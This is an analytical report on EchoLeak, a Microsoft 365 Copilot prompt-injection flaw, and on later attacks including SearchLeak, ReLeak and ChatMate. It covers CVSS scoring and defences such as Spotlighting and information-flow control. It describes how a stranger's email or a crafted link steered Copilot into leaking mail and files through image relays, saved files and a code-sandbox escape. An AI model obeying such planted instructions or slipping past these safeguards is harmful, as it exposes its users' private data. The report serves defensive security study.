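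Several accounts report that nobody used EchoLeak against a real organisation, but they offer little independent confirmation. Ravia passes on Microsoft's confirmation and adds only that Aim Labs is not aware of any affected customers. SC Media and heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* cite Microsoft for the same claim. In Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*, Gruss refers to evidence that no customers were affected, but the article does not describe it. CISA lists exploitation as "none", which means that it knew of no attacks, but it could not have inspected Copilot conversations or Microsoft's server logs to find out.

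The wording also varies in strength. "No customers were affected" is a stronger claim than Reddy and Gujral's "No evidence of exploitation", which covers only what somebody found. The value of the second claim depends on where they looked, and it would hold even if nobody had searched.

Microsoft was in a good position to search, at least for the zero-click variant. Three kinds of record could have shown an attack:

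- **Server logs.** In the Teams variant, a Microsoft server made the final request to the attacker. If Microsoft logged these requests, it could look for ones that came from a Copilot page and had company text in the address. Few legitimate requests would look like that.
- **Stored conversations.** Copilot keeps its conversations in the user's mailbox. An answer containing a reference-style image with an outside address would stand out.
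- **Incoming email.** Aim's email repeated the same instructions under many headings, and a search could find that pattern even though the classifier had missed it.

Companies delete logs after a time, and no published account establishes when the weakness first appeared in Copilot, so the logs may not cover the whole period in which it existed. In the link variant, the employee's own computer sent the request to the attacker, so Microsoft's servers would have no record of it. A search based on Aim's version of the email could miss an attack that used different wording. Searching customers' mailboxes and conversations also raises privacy questions, and Microsoft may not have done it.

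Microsoft's claim is still plausible. Aim's specialists needed about three months to understand Copilot well enough to attack it, and no earlier publication described the whole chain. But the individual techniques were public, so another group could have combined them, and a successful attacker would have had good reason to keep quiet. The lack of reported victims is weak support for the claim, because the employee would have seen at most a broken image. Nobody outside the company can check the claim, because Microsoft has not published which records it examined or what period they covered.

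After 11 June, customers that had kept their Copilot conversations could have checked a small part of it by searching them for images with unfamiliar addresses. Microsoft did not suggest this in the advisory text that exploitDog reproduces, and the assurance that users did not need to do anything may have discouraged such searches.

"Not affected" also does not mean "not exposed". Aim wrote that organisations had very likely been at risk until recently.

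### Whether an administrator could have prevented it

Ravia claimed that no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. This conflicts with Aim Security's landing page, where the company blames Copilot's default configuration. If the default was at fault, some other configuration should have been safer. The page mentions two measures: data loss prevention (DLP) tags and a setting that makes Copilot ignore external email. In Windows Central, Gruss also blamed the default configuration.

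The two measures on the landing page would have had different effects. A sensitivity label marks a document as, for example, confidential. A DLP policy can then act on the label, and Microsoft's July 2025 post describes using one to stop Copilot from summarising labelled files. Applied to EchoLeak, this would have worked as follows:

1. The organisation labels its sensitive files and sets a policy that keeps Copilot from using them.
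2. An employee asks a question, and Copilot retrieves the attacker's email.
3. The model follows the email's instructions and looks for the most sensitive item in its context.
4. The labelled files are not in the context, so the model picks something else, such as an unlabelled document or an earlier answer.

Labels may reduce how much the attack yields, depending on how consistently employees apply them to their files. They don't prevent the attack, so Ravia's claim still holds in this case.

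The email attack would fail if Copilot never used email from outside the organisation, because the attacker's instructions would not reach the model, however the email was worded and however weak the filters were. An attacker would have to plant the text somewhere else that Copilot reads, such as a shared document. This is why Ensar Seker of the security company SOCRadar, quoted by SC Media, recommended that organisations stop assistants like Copilot from taking in external email.

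The two accounts can both be true if Microsoft introduced that setting only after Aim's research, which would fit the landing page's use of the present tense. Microsoft's July 2025 post offers some support for this, because it lists labels, Purview (Microsoft's data governance suite) and DLP policies as ways to control what Copilot uses but does not mention excluding external email. However, a post about general principles need not list every setting. The evidence that such a setting existed by August 2026 does not show whether administrators had it in January 2025.

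Ravia's claim also depends on what counts as a setting. An administrator could always withhold Copilot from some or all employees, which would have protected them completely, but Ravia presumably meant settings that leave Copilot in use. He also qualifies the claim with "to the best of our knowledge". Without a dated record of when the external-email option first appeared, the claim is best limited to Copilot as most organisations ran it. Even an administrator who had the option would have lost answers based on customers' and suppliers' email by using it, and had no public warning about EchoLeak to justify that until 11 June 2025.

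## How severe it was: the scores of 9.3 and 7.5

Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 (Critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the standards agency NIST, rated it 7.5 (High). GCVE lists both scores. Both use version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), so the difference comes from how each organisation described the attack. Aim Security gave the 9.3 score to SC Media by email.

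FIRST, a US non-profit organisation that supports computer security incident response teams, owns CVSS. The base score covers the features of a flaw that are constant over time and across organisations, and it assumes a reasonable worst case. An analyst chooses a value for each of eight metrics, which are defined in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document*, and a formula converts the values into the score. The table shows the values Microsoft and NVD chose for EchoLeak and the number the formula uses for each.

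| Metric | What it measures | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How remote the attacker can be | Network (0.85) | Network (0.85) |
| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control | Low (0.77) | Low (0.77) |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
| User interaction | Whether anyone besides the attacker has to take part | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
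| Scope | Whether the flaw affects resources under a different security authority | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | Loss of secrecy | High (0.56) | High (0.56) |
| Integrity | Loss of trustworthiness in the data | Low (0.22) | None (0) |
| Availability | Loss of access to the service | None (0) | None (0) |

The two organisations disagree only about scope and integrity. Neither gives its reasons in the record.

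### Working out the two scores

The first four metrics produce an exploitability score, which is the same for both organisations:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

The three loss metrics produce an impact sub-score (ISS), which is 1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability). FIRST then uses one of two formulas, depending on scope. If scope is unchanged, as NVD judged:

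1. ISS = 1 − (0.44 × 1 × 1) = 0.56
2. Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595
3. Base score = 3.595 + 3.887 = 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5

If scope has changed, as Microsoft judged, the impact formula is different and the total is multiplied by 1.08:

1. ISS = 1 − (0.44 × 0.78 × 1) = 0.6568
2. Impact = 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 4.717
3. Base score = 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.293, which rounds up to 9.3

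CVSS always rounds scores up to the next tenth. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, on the NVD site, gives the same equations, so the two organisations used the same arithmetic.

Setting the scope to "changed" raises NVD's score from 7.5 to 8.6, setting the integrity loss to "low" raises it to 8.2, and doing both raises it to 9.3. Microsoft and NVD agree that the attack needed no user interaction and had low complexity, but those choices are also open to dispute, so the next table includes them.

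| Scope and integrity loss | As published | With user interaction required | With high complexity | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed, low (Microsoft) | 9.3 | 8.2 | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| Changed, none | 8.6 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| Unchanged, low | 8.2 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Unchanged, none (NVD) | 7.5 | 6.5 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

A CVSS score is Critical from 9.0, High from 7.0 and Medium from 4.0. Of the 16 combinations, only Microsoft's is Critical, while seven are High and eight are Medium. EchoLeak was therefore a Critical flaw only if all four of Microsoft's choices are right.

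Even then, the severity label is approximate. According to FIRST, a committee sorted real vulnerabilities into severity groups and then fitted the formula to its judgements, accepting deviations of up to 0.5. A combination of metric values that the committee expected to be High may score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3.

### Scope and integrity

In CVSS, a scope is the set of privileges that one security authority manages. A security authority is a mechanism that enforces access control, such as an application or an operating system. The scope changes when a flaw in a component under one authority affects resources under another. Aim Labs uses "scope" in a different sense in its term "LLM scope violation", so such a violation can leave the CVSS scope unchanged.

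There is a reasonable argument for Microsoft's choice. Copilot does not own the data that EchoLeak exposed, since the mailbox, SharePoint sites and Teams chats are separate services. FIRST treats a supporting component as part of an application's scope only if it serves that application alone, and Microsoft Graph serves many applications. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide* also counts a flaw in a web application as a scope change if it affects the user's browser, and EchoLeak made the employee's browser send a request the employee had not intended.

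Other examples in the guide favour NVD. SQL injection in a web application usually leaves scope unchanged, because the application and its database share credentials. Copilot likewise reads the user's data with the user's permissions. FIRST also finds no scope change when a malicious PDF lets an attacker compromise other files on the same operating system, provided the PDF reader has no authorisation system of its own. EchoLeak is close to this case, with an email in place of the PDF and Copilot in place of the reader. In another example, scope stays unchanged because the application already gave its users a valid path to the shared resources, as Copilot is meant to do.

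NVD's reading fits these examples better. The serious harm was the exposure of mail and files that Copilot already had permission to read, and the effect on the browser was a single image request. But the guide was not written with AI assistants in mind, and an analyst who treats the browser as the affected component can defend Microsoft's choice.

Microsoft has the stronger case on integrity, which FIRST defines as the trustworthiness and veracity of information. EchoLeak did not alter any stored email, file or chat, which may be why NVD recorded no integrity loss. But FIRST's guide gives maliciously altered web content as an example of an integrity problem, and Copilot's answer was content on a web page. The attacker's email added an image to that answer and removed a source, a change small enough to suit a low rating. FIRST asks analysts to count only outcomes they are confident an attacker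 can achieve, so a higher rating would need evidence that the attacker could dictate what the answer told the employee, which Aim Labs did not set out to show.

Combining NVD's scope with Microsoft's integrity rating gives 8.2, a score that neither organisation published.

Both organisations rated the confidentiality loss High, although an attacker who could not choose what Copilot retrieved had only partial control over what leaked. Under FIRST's definitions, the loss is Low if the attacker lacks that control or the amount is limited. It can still be High if the attacker obtains only some restricted information but its disclosure does direct, serious harm, as with an administrator's password. The EchoLeak email asked for the most sensitive item in the context, so High is the right value for a worst case. FIRST's guide includes a worked example, in which a web server discloses an administrator's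 password, with exactly NVD's values and a score of 7.5.

### The employee's question and the uncertain retrieval

EchoLeak was zero-click because the victim did not have to act on the attacker's content. The CVSS user interaction metric instead depends on whether the flaw can be exploited "solely at the will of the attacker" or whether another user, or a process that a user started, must take part in some way. The victim did have to ask Copilot a question, and according to SC Media, Aim's own video shows this.

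Taken literally, FIRST's definition makes user interaction Required. The main argument for None is that the metric should measure an obstacle to the attacker. An attacker who has to persuade a victim to install a program may fail, but employees with Copilot ask it questions anyway. On this view, the question is part of the system's normal operation, like a server answering its visitors. But the definition has no exception for routine actions, and EchoLeak could not run until an employee asked Copilot a question, whereas a server answers visitors whether or not any particular employee is at work.

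Microsoft has not always chosen None for user interaction when scoring Copilot flaws. According to STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026), it gave a flaw from March 2026 the same one-sentence description as EchoLeak but marked user interaction as required and scope as unchanged, for a score of 7.1. EchoLeak would have had the same vector (the list of chosen values) if Microsoft had kept its integrity rating, accepted NVD's view of scope and counted the employee's question as user interaction. The two attacks may have differed in ways not covered by the description, so the later score does not prove that Microsoft changed its mind.

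CVSS version 4.0 would make this choice less stark because it splits Required into Passive, for limited and involuntary interaction, and Active, for deliberate steps such as dismissing a warning. The employee's question fits Passive better than None or Active.

The complexity metric is Low if an attacker can expect repeatable success, and High if success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control. EchoLeak needed Copilot to retrieve the email and the model to follow its instructions, and the attacker controlled neither. FIRST's examples of High complexity include attacks in which the attacker must prepare the target environment to make the exploit more reliable, such as by repeatedly trying to win a race condition, a flaw that can be exploited only when two events happen in the right order. Sending a long email on many subjects to raise the chance of retrieval is similar preparation.

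Two of FIRST's rules support rating the attack complexity Low. User interaction has its own metric, so analysts must not count the wait for the employee's question towards complexity. They must also assume that the attacker knows the target system well, including its default defences, so the three months that Aim's researchers spent studying Copilot do not count either. The rating therefore depends on how often the attack works once the employee has asked a suitable question. Aim Labs showed that the attack can work but did not publish a success rate. Low would be correct if it worked nine times in ten, but High would be easier to defend if it worked once in fifty. A High rating would reduce Microsoft's score to 7.5 and NVD's to 5.9.

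The ratings for the other two exploitability metrics are easier to defend. Privileges Required is None because the attacker needed no account. Attack Vector is Network because FIRST's guide assigns that value to attacks that trick a program into sending sensitive data to a server the attacker chooses, as EchoLeak did in its last step.

The published evidence best supports a CVSS 3.1 vector with unchanged scope, low integrity loss, low attack complexity and required user interaction, which gives 7.1. If the user's question to Copilot counts as normal operation rather than user interaction, the score is 8.2. Both scores are High, although Microsoft's 9.3 is closer to how security staff would probably have felt about a stranger's email that could send out their board papers.

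### The score after the fix

Microsoft also filled in the three temporal metrics, which adjust the base score for circumstances that change. It entered "unproven" for exploit code (0.91), "official fix" for the remedy (0.95) and "confirmed" for the reliability of the report (1):

9.3 × 0.91 × 0.95 × 1 = 8.040, which rounds up to 8.1

NVD did not publish temporal metrics. Applying Microsoft's would lower NVD's score from 7.5 to 6.5. The temporal score of 8.1 for Microsoft's rating matches the one in STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) for another Copilot flaw, from October 2025, to which Microsoft assigned an identical vector.

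The "unproven" value is questionable. FIRST reserves it for flaws with no available exploit code or with only a theoretical exploit. Aim Labs had attacked the live product and published its method. Microsoft may have chosen the value before that publication, but "unproven" was still in the record after Microsoft's February 2026 update. If the value were "proof of concept", the score would be 8.4.

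A larger problem is that CVSS lowers a score by only 5% when an official fix exists. That makes sense for software that customers still have to update, but not for a hosted service. EchoLeak has a temporal score of 8.1, though nobody could still exploit it if Microsoft's fix was complete.

### CISA's assessment and the exploitation forecast

CISA sorts flaws with a scheme called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, which helps organisations decide how urgently to act. It has no overall score. The GCVE copy of the record has three of CISA's values for EchoLeak, in an assessment dated 14 June 2025:

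- Exploitation: none. CISA knew of no attacks. The scheme has a separate value for flaws with a public proof of concept, which Aim's publication arguably justified.
- Automatable: yes. An attacker can reliably automate the steps from finding a target to exploiting the flaw. Sending one generic email to thousands of addresses is easy to automate, but each attack still had to wait for an employee's question.
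- Technical impact: total. The attacker gains complete control of the software or complete access to its information.

CISA first recorded the impact as partial, on 11 June, according to the change history in an OpenCVE database. The history includes no reason for the later change. Partial seems the better description, because an EchoLeak email could expose only what Copilot had placed in the context for one employee, and perhaps only half a page at a time.

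The other common measure is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a statistical model that estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Its estimates for EchoLeak have varied widely. The OpenCVE history shows about 0.13% in early July 2025 and 0.37% by mid-July, and a copy from 2026 shows 11.3%. GCVE lists 7.17% for 16 November 2026, higher than for about 94% of the flaws that EPSS rates.

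Taken literally, that is a 7% chance that within a month someone would exploit a flaw Microsoft had fixed 18 months earlier. The figure is possible, since failed attempts may count as exploitation activity, but it is weak evidence of danger to customers. The rise is more likely due to how much people have written about EchoLeak. STAR Labs reports an estimate of only 0.52%, in June 2026, for the October 2025 flaw, which has the same CVSS vector but has had far less publicity. According to the OpenCVE copy, EchoLeak was also not in CISA's catalogue of flaws with known exploitation.

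### Whether the alarm was justified

Gruss told Goldman that he "would be terrified" if he led a company introducing AI agents. He compared EchoLeak to design flaws of the 1990s that caused decades of trouble, and said he was most concerned that the attack could apply to other products, including Salesforce's Agentforce and tools connected through Anthropic's Model Context Protocol. Ensar Seker of SOCRadar told SC Media that the discovery exposed "a critical shift in cybersecurity risk" and a broader flaw in how companies build AI assistants.

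Several facts support these scores. An organisation could be exposed without making a mistake, the attack could reach a wide range of its data, and the victim had no suspicious link to avoid. The underlying weakness was also not unique to Microsoft.

One argument against the alarm is that Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak before anyone outside Microsoft and Aim is known to have learned of it, and it reported no affected customers. Readers who saw "critical" in a headline on 11 June had nothing to fix. Aim's demonstration showed that the attack was possible, but without a success rate nobody can estimate how often such emails would have leaked data. Gruss named other products as a concern, but the Fortune article describes no working attack on them. Willison and Zenity Labs, both outside researchers, thought the techniques were mostly familiar.

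Aim also had a commercial interest. According to Goldman, it was offering interim protections to clients that used other AI agents. Microsoft confirmed the vulnerability, but Aim's commercial interest is a reason to discount the more sweeping statements about what the finding meant for everyone else.

The two sides disagree partly because one is talking about severity and the other about risk. FIRST warns that CVSS measures severity and that organisations should not use it alone to assess risk, which also depends on exposure and threat. EchoLeak was severe throughout. It put customers at real risk until May 2025, before they knew about it, but that risk had almost disappeared by the time they read about it. The alarm was justified as a warning about assistants built like Copilot, but overstated where it suggested that EchoLeak itself endangered customers in June.

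### Whether CVSS suits flaws like EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a chain of vulnerabilities, while CVSS rates them individually. FIRST's guide allows an analyst to score a chain by combining the easiest exploitability with the worst impact, but also asks the analyst to list the separate flaws and their scores. Microsoft published one identifier and one score for the whole chain, so a reader cannot tell how serious the gap in link redaction or the Teams service would have been on its own.

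The complexity metric, which can only be Low or High, is also poorly suited to attacks on a language model, because the same email may work once and fail the next time. Even an analyst who had measured the success rate would have to reduce it to one of those two values.

A single base score also hides how much depends on who is using Copilot. CVSS can account for this through its environmental metrics, which each organisation sets for itself. One of them is the confidentiality requirement, which depends on how sensitive the organisation's data is. Applied to NVD's vector, before any temporal adjustment, it gives:

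- Low requirement: 6.42 × (0.5 × 0.56) + 3.887 = 5.685, which rounds up to 5.7
- Medium requirement: no change from 7.5
- High requirement: 6.42 × (1.5 × 0.56) + 3.887 = 9.280, which rounds up to 9.3

So a law firm could raise NVD's score of 7.5 to Microsoft's 9.3 without changing its view of scope or integrity. Scores for two customers can differ by more than NVD's and Microsoft's do.

CVSS 4.0 removes one source of the disagreement because it has no scope metric. According to Sophos' *Prioritizing patching*, analysts rate the harm to the vulnerable system and the harm to other systems separately. An analyst could record the lost mail and files without first deciding whether Copilot and SharePoint are under the same authority, but would still have to decide which system each loss belongs to. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the specification for version 4.0, the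 score also assumes the highest threat severity until an analyst enters better information, so an unknown success rate would not lower it. A copy of the EchoLeak record at INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, listed the version 4.0 score as pending analysis.

FIRST's guide also lets others extend CVSS 3.1 with new groups of metrics, provided they don't change the existing formulas, and it mentions a proposed privacy extension. Under these rules, an extension could record, for example, how often an injected instruction succeeded.

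OWASP has been developing a separate AI Vulnerability Scoring System since 2025. It starts from a CVSS base score and adds factors for AI agents, such as how independently an agent acts, which tools it controls and how unpredictable it is. Some of these factors would add little for EchoLeak, because Copilot was answering a question and could not send email on its own. Unpredictability is harder to score because it helped the attacker in one way and hindered them in another. Microsoft could not be sure that Copilot would ignore a stranger's instructions, but the attack might also fail if Copilot did not follow them.

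## Later attacks on Copilot and the defences that would break the chain

EchoLeak worked only if the classifier missed the email, Copilot retrieved it, the model followed its instructions, and the image got past both link redaction and the content security policy. Microsoft could stop the attack by blocking any one of these steps, but other attacks could still exploit the underlying weakness. Willison (2025) calls this weakness the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out.

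Later disclosures can show whether Microsoft's May 2025 fix removed the weakness or only closed one attack chain. If it removed the weakness, later attacks should look quite different from EchoLeak. Otherwise, they should reuse most of EchoLeak's steps and replace only those that Microsoft repaired.

### SearchLeak

Varonis published SearchLeak on 15 June 2026, after Microsoft had fixed it as CVE-2026-42824. The attack targeted the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot and began with a link instead of an email. It combined three flaws, and Varonis writes that each was necessary:

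1. **A prompt inside a link.** The link led to a genuine Microsoft address. Copilot's search page accepted a query from the address itself, and the model followed it as an instruction. An attacker could therefore have Copilot search the victim's mail and put what it found into the address of an image.
2. **A filter that ran too late.** Copilot neutralised HTML, the language of web pages, by making the browser show it as plain text. It did this only when the answer was complete. Copilot displays an answer while the model is still writing it, so the browser found the image and requested it before the filter ran.
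3. **A relay through Bing.** The content security policy allowed images from Bing. One of Bing's services fetched an outside address that the caller supplied, and that address carried the stolen text to the attacker's server.

In the demonstration, the attacker used Copilot to obtain the subject line of an email. Subject lines can be sensitive because many services put login codes in them. Varonis says the attack could also reach calendar entries and files in SharePoint and OneDrive, since Copilot searched with the victim's permissions.

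The third flaw repeats EchoLeak's last step with a different Microsoft server, Bing, which was already on the list of image sources that Aim Labs published in 2025. The second flaw resembles the gap in link redaction. The filter did not recognise EchoLeak's reference-style markdown links. It did handle the kind of HTML that SearchLeak used, but only after the browser had acted on it. Varonis advises developers to clean the output as the browser displays it, which would also have caught the reference-style links.

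The first flaw had been public for months in the consumer version of Copilot. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes Reprompt, an attack Varonis disclosed in January that also began with a prompt inside a genuine Microsoft link. Some of the consumer version's safeguards against leaks checked only the first request, so the researchers had Copilot repeat its actions. Microsoft fixed Reprompt, and customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot were not exposed to it. But Varonis found that a prompt in a link also worked on the enterprise search page, which surprised its researchers, who expected stronger safeguards there.

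The technique appeared again in CoSnitch, a chain of three flaws that Varonis reported to Microsoft in December 2025. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*, the researchers questioned Copilot about its refusals until they knew enough to build a link that ran a prompt as soon as the victim clicked it. Microsoft fixed the chain on its servers. It is tracked as CVE-2026-24301 and has a severity score of 8.8.

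Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical, although its CVSS score was much lower than EchoLeak's. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the NVD. The scores differ because of a single metric, user interaction. Microsoft first marked it as required, which fits an attack that needs a click, and described the flaw as command injection. A copy of the record from later in June lists no user interaction, a score of 7.5 and a new description, "missing authentication for critical function". The new description fits SearchLeak better than command injection did, because it places the fault in the link step, where the page ran a prompt without establishing that the user meant to send it.

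### ReLeak

Simonovich published ReLeak on 3 December 2026, with "One Year After EchoLeak" in its subtitle. The attack starts exactly as EchoLeak did, with a stranger's unread email that Copilot retrieves while it answers an ordinary question. Antipov (2026) reported on the Russian security site SecurityLab, in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, that the employee did not have to approve any extra permission. The three chains differ in how they got the data out.

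**An image relayed by Bing (CVE-2026-124115).** Copilot put the data in the address of an image, the browser loaded the image automatically, and Bing passed the data to the attacker's server. Antipov notes that the attack is similar to SearchLeak, which needed a click.

**Background processing of saved files (CVE-2026-124132).** Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file and saved it to OneDrive or SharePoint with a link inside that contained the data. Background software on a Microsoft server then processed the file and contacted the link. Pravda.ru's *Ваш рабочий ИИ молча пересылает секреты* reports that in Cato's tests the requests arrived between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, although nobody had opened the file. The two safeguards meant to stop EchoLeak from sending data out don't apply here, because link redaction checks the answer on the screen and the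 content security policy restricts the employee's browser.

**The code interpreter (CVE-2026-78501).** Copilot can write and run small programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. They run in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from everything else. Microsoft promised in its documentation that no network traffic could enter or leave it. Cato's researchers broke the isolation and had the code send data straight to their own server.

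The sandbox had already failed once that year. Lahav (2026), in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, showed that a malicious document could lead to a sandbox escape and give an attacker a live channel for sending questions to the victim's Copilot and reading the replies. HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開* explains that the sandbox had no internet connection by design, but the machine it ran on did. Microsoft fixed that flaw in April 2026, and Cato reported another escape less than five months later. The published summaries do not establish whether the two escapes had the same cause.

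Microsoft received Cato's three reports between 29 July and 20 August 2026 and released fixes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. Antipov does not match these dates to the chains, so the time to each fix can only be given as a range. The first took 28 to 50 days, the second 83 to 105 and the third 87 to 109. Cato published 18 days after the last fix. As with EchoLeak, the finders know of no affected customers or real attacks. AIAIAI.FYI rates the story as credible but not independently confirmed, though Microsoft's fixes and CVE numbers show that the company accepted the flaws as real.

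Antipov reports a score for only one of the three, the code interpreter flaw, which has a CVSS 3.1 score of 8.6, revised from 7.4. For a flaw with changed scope, a high loss of confidentiality and no other loss, the CVSS formula gives 7.4 if the attack requires user interaction and 8.6 if it does not. Antipov does not list the underlying values, so the match may be a coincidence. If it is not, the analysts who scored ReLeak reconsidered the same question that EchoLeak raised, whether an employee's ordinary request to Copilot counts as taking part in the attack.

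Cato's researchers also directed AI agents to write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. Aim Labs did not mention any such help in 2025. There is no figure for how much time the agents saved, but automation makes this kind of trial and error easier for attackers as well as researchers.

### What came back and what seems to have held

| Attack | Source of the instructions | User action | Way out | Time from report to fix |
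|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Teams variant) | Stranger's email | Asks Copilot an ordinary question | Image relayed by a Teams server | 90 to 150 days |
| SearchLeak | Link to a genuine Microsoft address | Clicks the link | Image relayed by Bing | Not published |
| ReLeak, image | Stranger's email | Asks Copilot an ordinary question | Image relayed by Bing | Between 28 and 109 days |
| ReLeak, saved file | Stranger's email | Asks Copilot an ordinary question | Microsoft's background processing of the file | Between 28 and 109 days |
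| ReLeak, code | Stranger's email | Asks Copilot an ordinary question | Direct request from code that Copilot ran | Between 28 and 109 days |

Varonis gives no date for its report on SearchLeak. Microsoft reserved the CVE number on 30 April 2026 and published the record on 4 June, so it probably knew of the flaw for at least five weeks before then.

About fourteen months after the fix, the first half of the EchoLeak attack still worked. A stranger's email could reach the model and direct what it did with the employee's data. Antipov writes that Microsoft had changed its protective mechanisms in the meantime, but that Copilot could still take instructions from an untrusted source as part of its task.

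EchoLeak used Teams as a relay, and two later attacks, SearchLeak and ReLeak, used Bing. Microsoft received the ReLeak report at least 55 days after it published the SearchLeak record. Microsoft most likely fixed SearchLeak at a step before the Bing relay. All three of SearchLeak's flaws were necessary, so fixing the link or the timing of the filter would have broken the chain without changing Bing's service. Alternatively, Cato may have found a second Bing service that behaved the same way. In either case, the general problem of allowed servers that fetch outside addresses for anybody would have remained.

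The repairs to reference-style markdown and the Teams service seem to have lasted, since none of the accounts of the later attacks mentions either. This is modest evidence, because researchers report the route that worked and seldom list those that failed, and the summaries of ReLeak do not explain how its image got past link redaction. Still, a server-side fix of a specific fault should be expected to last.

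The record of 2026 mostly fits the second prediction. Microsoft closed individual routes, some of them quickly, but the model kept its access to both private data and text from strangers. Copilot's new abilities to save files and run code made matters worse, because each created a way for data to leave that the EchoLeak attack had not used. Microsoft's list of flaws also grew. *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), a Microsoft notice of 7 May, reports another, but such notices give too little detail to show whether it is the same kind of flaw.

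### Which defence breaks which step

A design-level defence changes what the system can do, so that an attack fails even when the attacker has deceived the model. Reddy and Gujral's table of defences contains untested predictions about EchoLeak only. One prediction is that restricting the output format would stop the attack. This defence seems to have narrower use after ReLeak, because two of the three ReLeak chains did not need to put anything in the on-screen answer.

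The table below applies five defences to the later attacks as well. Its entries are also inferences from how each attack works, on the assumption that each defence works as intended.

| Defence | EchoLeak and ReLeak's image chain | SearchLeak | ReLeak's saved file | ReLeak's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep outside email apart from internal data | Stops it | No effect | Stops it | Stops it |
| Mark untrusted text | Makes it less likely | No effect | Makes it less likely | Makes it less likely |
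| Track data and block its flow outward | Stops it if loading an image counts as sending | Stops it on the same condition | Stops it if the file keeps its labels | Stops it if running code counts as a controlled action |
| Strict rules for output and images | Stops it | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| Ask the user | Depends on what the question shows | Stops it if Copilot asks before running the prompt | Stops it if Copilot asks before saving | Stops it if Copilot asks before running code |

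SearchLeak differs from the other attacks because its instructions reached Copilot as the user's own request rather than in retrieved content. Every defence against planted text is designed to treat that request as trusted.

### Keeping outside email apart from internal data

The most direct defence is to keep strangers' emails and the company's files out of the same context, so that the emails can't be used to steal the files. The bluntest version is the administrators' option to keep external email out of Copilot's answers, which existed by August 2026, about when Cato reported ReLeak. An organisation using it would presumably have been safe from all three chains.

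This defence would make Copilot much less useful to anybody whose work involves people outside the company. A buyer could no longer ask it which suppliers had replied, and an account manager could no longer ask it to summarise a customer's complaint. A less strict version would let Copilot use outside email or internal data in an answer, but not both. The buyer could then ask for a summary of the replies, but Copilot could not compare them with the company's own orders, which is often the reason for asking.

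To illustrate how often the rule would interfere, suppose, with invented numbers, that one in ten passages Copilot retrieves comes from outside and that it puts ten passages in the context. If the passages are independent, the chance that at least one comes from outside is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With twenty passages it is about 88%. In reality, outside passages cluster in some questions, so the share of affected answers would be lower. But the rule would still change everyday use, because Copilot would have to drop one kind of source from many answers.

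The separation also needs a reliable test for which content comes from outside. For email, the sender's address is a good start, but it fails when a colleague forwards a supplier's message or pastes part of it into a Teams chat, because the text then arrives from an internal account. ChatMate began with a document that the victim uploaded, which no rule about email would have caught. The label has to stay with the text when it is copied or forwarded, and existing office software does not record the origin of every pasted paragraph.

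### Marking untrusted text

Marking gives up much less, because the outside text stays in the context, inside tags that mark it as text the model should not obey. Reddy and Gujral describe this as strict partitioning and argue that a "hard separation" of trusted and untrusted content could have blocked EchoLeak. They also write that outside email should never appear inline with internal documents. Tags are a weaker measure than the separation they argue for, because the tagged email is still inline.

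The tags must also be hard to forge. An attacker who knows the closing tag can include it in the email, which makes the rest of the message appear to be outside the marked part. A system can prevent this by removing such tags from incoming text or by choosing a new random tag for each request.

Microsoft researchers have tested a stronger form of the idea. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) compares putting delimiters around the outside text, inserting a special character between its words, and encoding the whole text. With OpenAI's GPT models, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from over 50% to below 2%, and the models did their tasks almost as well as before. Encoding suits only capable models, because weaker ones make mistakes when decoding the text.

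Those attacks did not adapt to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to each of 12 published defences, including Spotlighting. The attacks got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported near-zero success rates for most of them. A stranger who emails a Copilot user has fewer chances to adapt than a researcher with direct access to the model, unless they practise on their own Copilot account first. Marking is worth having because it barely reduces usefulness, but it is not reliable enough to protect a mailbox by itself.

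### Tracking data and blocking its flow outward

Information-flow control accepts that the model will sometimes obey the wrong person, and checks where the data is going. Each piece of text carries two labels. One records whether its source is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the system combines several pieces, the result gets the more restrictive value of each label. It is untrusted if any ingredient was untrusted, and its permitted readers are only those who were permitted to read every ingredient:

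R(result) = R(a) ∩ R(b)

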